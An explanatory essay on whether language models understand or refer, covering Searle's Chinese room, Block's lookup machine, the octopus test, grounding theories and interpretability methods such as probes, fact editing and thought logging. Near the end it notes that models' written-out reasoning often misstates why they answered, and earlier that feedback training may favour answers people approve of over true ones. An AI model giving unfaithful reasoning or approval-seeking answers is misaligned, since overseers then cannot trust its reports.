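A machine might one day pass all these tests. It would fetch new toys by name, use the word "haiku" as it had defined it, catch the falling cup and step back from the falling knife. Some philosophers think it could still understand nothing, and they argue this with imaginary cases in which good answers come from something other than understanding.

### The man in the room

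In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room. People outside push in notes written in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses an English rulebook to choose which characters to send back, going only by the shapes of the characters he received. His replies are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand Chinese.

The argument about computers has three premises:

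- A program handles symbols only by their shape and order (syntax).
- Understanding a language requires grasping what its words mean (semantics).
- Syntax alone isn't enough for semantics.

It follows that a computer can't understand Chinese just by running a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also reports Searle's broader conclusion that minds must come from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. More testing can't settle the matter, because Searle stipulates that the room passes every test.

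The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one part of the system. Nobody expects a single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain to understand Chinese, and perhaps the man, the rulebook and the notes understand it together. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand. Defenders of the reply say that his head would now contain two systems, one of which understands Chinese without his knowing. This sounds strange, but so does memorising such a rulebook. GPT-3 uses roughly 175 billion weights to produce each word. A man doing that calculation by hand, at one multiplication per second, would need about 5,500 years per word, and our intuitions about whether anything in that situation understands Chinese may be unreliable.

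Søgaard challenges the third premise, which he calls an empirical claim that may be true or false. Searle thought it was true by the nature of syntax. It is hard to see which experiment could decide between them, since Searle would say the room lacks semantics however it behaved. But Søgaard is right that the whole argument depends on this premise, and that the story of the room will do little to persuade someone who already doubts it.

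### The machine that looks everything up

Ned Block's machine, from 1981, looks up its answers instead of following rules to compose them. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as this one and prints the next line. Chen and colleagues think this case fits current arguments about "mere retrieval" better than Searle's room does.

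Block's premises are that the machine would talk as sensibly as a person, and that all the intelligence in its answers would belong to its programmers. If both are true, two systems can behave alike although only one understands, so understanding can't simply be sensible behaviour.

Nobody could build the machine, because even with only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred words, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Language models aren't tables of this kind. Søgaard points out that most of them are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text, so they have to predict the rest, and he argues that this requires semantics.

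The first half of his reply is stronger than the second. A network can save memory by learning crude regularities. Søgaard himself mentions a model that has learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop, which is more than memorising but hardly semantics. Finding out how much more a model has learned requires tests with new cases.

Block could also accept that no such machine will ever exist, because he needed only the possibility of one to show that behaviour and understanding are different things. But the impossibility of building it matters a great deal to somebody judging a real machine, because it removes one rival explanation of good answers. A real table is also finite. Block's covers only an hour of conversation, so his machine could not reply after that.

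### The octopus

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described a different thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. But when the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

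Bender and Koller assume that meaning connects expressions with something outside language, and that the octopus receives only expressions. They conclude that it can't learn the connection, however good it is at spotting patterns. Unlike Searle's room, the octopus fails a test, so they are also making a prediction about behaviour.

The prediction about the bear hasn't held up well. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks because they have learned from thousands of people's writing on such subjects, not just two islanders' gossip. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) explain that text can teach so much because people's concepts produced it. A learner may therefore be able to infer the concepts from the text, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also mention AlphaFold, a network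 that predicts the shapes of proteins, which often left room for a zinc ion in exactly the right place even though it had never been given one in training.

They also discuss a harder test, in which the octopus has to say which of several objects is a coconut. They concede that it lacks part of the concept, namely what a coconut looks like, and compare it to people who couldn't identify water by its chemical composition because they didn't know that water is H₂O. The comparison is a little generous to the octopus, since those people could still recognise water when they saw it.

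### An octopus with eyes and arms

A vision-language model can pick out the coconut in a photograph, so it passes the test that the octopus fails. But Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine a model trained on complete recordings of what people saw, heard and did. It would connect "coconut" with the look, weight and sound of coconuts, but it would still only be predicting the next piece of a recording, as a language model predicts the next word. It would never have interacted with a coconut.

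Their criterion is whether success and failure in the world have shaped the model's internal states. In the robotics project SayCan, a language model broke requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out. Nobody adjusted the language model when the robot failed, so in their view the robot's body added nothing to what the model's words referred to. They contrast this with an agent in a virtual room that looked at an object, received the text "This is a dax", and later earned a reward for picking up the dax when told to.

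A follow-up post to *The Vector Grounding Problem* also discusses newer models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, and the robot's own posture and movements. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because they help the robot act successfully. The octopus thought experiment describes such a system poorly. Whether it better describes a general-purpose model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which steered a simulated humanoid through household tasks, depends on how OpenAI trained the model, which can't be inferred from the humanoid's success rate.

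None of this would have persuaded Searle. He considered a robot with the Chinese room inside its head, and argued that the man in the room would receive the pictures from its camera as more symbols he couldn't read.

### The table and the equation again

The same dispute arises on a small scale when a table scores 83% on an exam about falling objects and an equation scores 76%. Chen and colleagues use this case to compare four ideas of what understanding is.

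If understanding is an ability, answers to new questions will count in the equation's favour, but it is hard to tell from a score which ability it has. An equation that does well in a vacuum may count as understanding falling objects in general, or only those falling without air.

If understanding depends on an internal model, the program with the equation has a better claim to understanding than the other program, even on questions that both answer correctly. But having the right formula inside may not be enough. We would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law if they kept misapplying it, even if a scan showed the law encoded in their brain.

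Either view can add a requirement about a system's history. If the table's entries are real measurements, they came from real falling objects, air resistance included. Unexpectedly, that might count as some understanding of those particular falls, though hardly of gravity. The example doesn't specify where the equation came from, so we can't compare their histories. Chen and colleagues also describe an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Learning about another Alex, whom it has never met, would have left it in exactly the same internal state. People who say that it understands only the first Alex are relying on its history, since its behaviour and workings fit both equally well.

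Requiring experience for understanding doesn't separate the two programs, since presumably neither feels anything. The requirement is more tempting in other cases, such as when a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that the girl hasn't experienced love, not that she misuses the word.

Training can also improve a model on one of these requirements while making it worse on another. For example, developers sometimes train a model on text written by another model, which can improve its performance but weaken its connection to the things the text is about.

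### What could make a machine's words refer?

Understanding falling objects is different from referring to them, and *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) addresses only reference. If ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that spells out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the trail isn't about anybody. But suppose a student called Luke texts the same sentence to someone after reading it in a short, mistaken article. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. He still refers to Peano, even though his only belief about him is wrong.

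Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Common nouns work the same way: people use "beech" to refer to beeches even if they can't tell them from elms. A language model's training text also has this kind of history, so Mandelkern and Linzen reject the argument that a model's words can't refer because it receives only strings of symbols.

They don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. That depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, and perhaps on whether it can intend, in some minimal way, to use words as others do. They finish by imagining Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to chat normally, most of us would accept that he could refer to Peano. That seems right, but our confidence may come from everything else we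 assume about Izzy because he is human.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that reference is an optional part of meaning. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and we understand "aphid-sized accordion" although nobody has ever seen one. Even "postage stamp" doesn't depend on a particular kind of object. A stamp could be made of glass or exist only online, as long as somebody pays for it and it gets a letter delivered. On this view, the word's meaning lies mainly in its conceptual role, or its connections to "pay", "letter" and "deliver", and a language model can learn many of these connections from text. This is close to functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies as Searle's target. Functionalism holds that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of.

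Mollo and Millière require a model to be connected to the world, not just to have connections between words. They accept an indirect link through people's writing, just as most of us can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near any. But they also require a standard by which the model can be wrong about the world. Predicting the next word doesn't supply one, because a model can succeed at it by predicting a false sentence. They find the standard in the later stage of training, when people rank a chatbot's answers partly by whether they are true. An internal state that helps the model give true answers then has a function that concerns the world. It can have this function even if the model is often wrong, just as a rabbit that bolts at every rustle is responding to the threat of foxes even though there usually isn't one.

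One worry is that the people who rank the answers can reward only what they believe is true, so if they all share a false belief, training favours the falsehood. The model's job may then be to produce answers that people approve of, much as the networks in the photograph game had the job of picking the right picture by any means available. Mollo and Millière could answer that a pupil whose teacher makes mistakes still learns words that refer. A reader of their later post raised another worry, that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they work, and nobody thinks those controllers refer to anything.

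### Words that history doesn't reach

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. They accept the argument for names, and in a limited way for words like "water", but object that most words don't work like this. The history of "democracy" doesn't lead back to an object that somebody once pointed at. "Here" refers to wherever the speaker is, and it is unclear where a language model is. Adjectives are also a problem for the argument. If John and James are hunting each other, we can say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, while James chased John skilfully but not athletically. Both descriptions are of the same event, which can't be both skilful and unskilful, so Baggio and Murphy conclude that such words depend on how people think about the event.

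Their more basic objection is that people refer to things by using words with an intention, and the words themselves don't refer. They say that language models can't form such intentions. They ask us to imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell out English sentences. It might be as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia, but they think its fluency would plainly have no philosophical importance. This example may help their opponents, though, because if the two models are equally fluent, they differ in where their training sentences came from, which is what Mandelkern and Linzen say matters.

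Baggio and Murphy want to keep calling a model's sentences false. If a chatbot's sentence "Peano taught in Bologna" were about nobody, it would be false only under a reader's interpretation, which would make it harder to hold chatbots to the facts. They suggest treating the character a chatbot plays, rather than the network behind it, as the member of the community.

### Five positions and a sixth

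Søgaard sorts these views by whether they allow a language model word-to-word meaning, whether they allow it reference, and where the reference comes from.

| Position | Word-to-word meaning? | Reference? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No, only syntax | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because the model's system of concepts matches other representations of the world |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, because its words belong to a chain of use |
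| 5 | Yes | Only for chatbots, because people gave them feedback |
| 6 | Yes | Yes, for the reasons in both 3 and 4 |

Søgaard places Searle, Bender and Koller in the first position, Piantadosi and Hill in the second, Mandelkern and Linzen in the fourth, and Mollo and Millière in the fifth. Baggio and Murphy also fall in the second. Søgaard defends the sixth. He thinks that colour words get their reference mainly from the structure of a model's concepts, and that names get theirs mainly from chains of use.

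He suspects that the first two positions differ less than they seem to. Models draw so many correct inferences that people who say models have only syntax probably just mean that the models' words do not refer to anything. This may be true of some of these people, but Searle surely meant the claim literally.

Søgaard objects to the fifth position by imagining a language model already so good at dialogue that training it on human feedback changes none of its weights. The resulting chatbot is identical to the original, yet the fifth position implies that only the chatbot's words refer. If copies of both spread across the internet, whether a copy's words mean anything would depend on which file it came from. Søgaard finds this absurd. But anyone who accepts Putnam's Twin Earth argument already believes that two people in identical internal states can refer to different substances because their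 histories differ. Mollo and Millière also don't limit reference to chatbots as strictly as the classification suggests. They think a model trained only to predict moves in a board game may come to represent the board without human feedback.

Søgaard objects that the fourth position requires too little. Two models learn from the sentence "Benny slams the door". One learns to predict "door" after "slams", the other after "Benny". Both have the same connection to the sentence's author, but only the first has learned anything about slamming. This is a good argument against treating history as enough for understanding. It is less effective against Mandelkern and Linzen, who claim only that the words refer. In their example, Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. A behavioural test, such as asking each model what Maria slams, would easily distinguish Søgaard's two models.

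### When would a test be decisive?

The value of a test result depends on which of these views is right and on whether the tester wants to know about understanding or reference.

| View | If the machine passes | If the machine fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding is an ability | Decisive, if the test covers enough new situations | Decisive, unless the failure was a slip |
| Understanding is a conceptual role or an internal model | Good evidence, once we can rule out memorised answers | Evidence that part of the concept is missing |
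| Reference comes from history | Weak evidence | Almost no evidence |
| Understanding requires a brain or conscious experience | No evidence by itself | Adds nothing |

Behaviour is decisive only on the view in the first row, and even there a real test covers only a sample of it. On the view in the second row, tests mostly examine links between words. If meaning lies in conceptual role, a model that defines "slant rhyme" correctly but misjudges which pairs of words are slant rhymes has a real gap in what the term means to it.

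The third row is the oddest. Luke would fail any quiz about Peano, but that would have no bearing on whether he can refer to Peano. Passing counts for a little more, because Mandelkern and Linzen take a chatbot's ordinary conversation as some sign that it belongs with other speakers. Mollo and Millière would treat the records of how a company trained its model as better evidence than the model's answers. They also stress that they are not claiming that language models understand anything, so *The Vector Grounding Problem* and a paper that denies that language models understand can both be right.

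Tests can still be useful for people on the view in the last row. We know other people have brains, and we assume they have experiences, so we can infer the rest from their behaviour. Someone who holds this view thinks the same assumption about a machine is false or at least unsupported, and that no number of correct answers can justify it.

### Looking inside

Since behaviour leaves so much open, it seems natural to look inside the network. Chalmers proposes a long-term project he calls thought logging, which would do for a machine what Lewis wanted to do for Karl. A second system would examine the network's internal workings and keep a list of what the network believes, wants and considers probable. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, then a judgment that moving the queen to f8 has a 0.8 probability of winning, and then the goal of making that move.

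Such a log has to record how concepts are combined as well as which ones are active, because "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". It also has to distinguish goals from beliefs, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants a war.

A probe is a small program that learns to read a fact off a network's internal numbers. Researchers trained a network on moves in the board game Othello, then trained probes to report which colour of piece was on each square. The probes worked well, but a probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information. The researchers therefore changed the numbers to represent the black piece on e4 as white, and the network made moves that suited a white piece there. This is still a behavioural test, except that the experimenters altered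 the network instead of the question.

Researchers found a layer in a language model that seemed to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and they edited it to place the tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the edit looked like a change of belief. But when the text began "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had changed something narrower than what we would call a belief about where the tower is, and the researchers could find that out only from what the model wrote.

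A third method splits a network's activity into millions of features, about half of which people or models can interpret. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature became active at mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers increased its activity, the model brought up the bridge repeatedly. Other bridges could also activate the feature, so "Golden Gate Bridge" was at best an approximate label. Chalmers also considers the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This reasoning is in plain English, so it doesn't need to be interpreted, but it is often an inaccurate account of why the model gave its answer.

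Even with these limits, looking inside helps where behavioural evidence is weakest. It could tell the table from the equation without new questions, and it has already shown that networks that won the photograph game weren't using our categories. However, it can't settle whether Quine's "rabbit" means a rabbit or an undetached rabbit part. Researchers train a probe for "rabbit" by labelling the scenes that contain one, and they would give the same labels if they were looking for undetached rabbit parts. Looking inside won't satisfy Searle either, because Chalmers deliberately uses "belief" and "goal" in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can have the goal of reaching 70 degrees.

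He does think one principle about goals holds for machines as well as people, because it is plausibly part of what having a goal is. An agent with a goal tends to do what it believes will achieve that goal. If the log for the chess program listed losing as its goal, but the program kept winning, we would conclude that the log was wrong.
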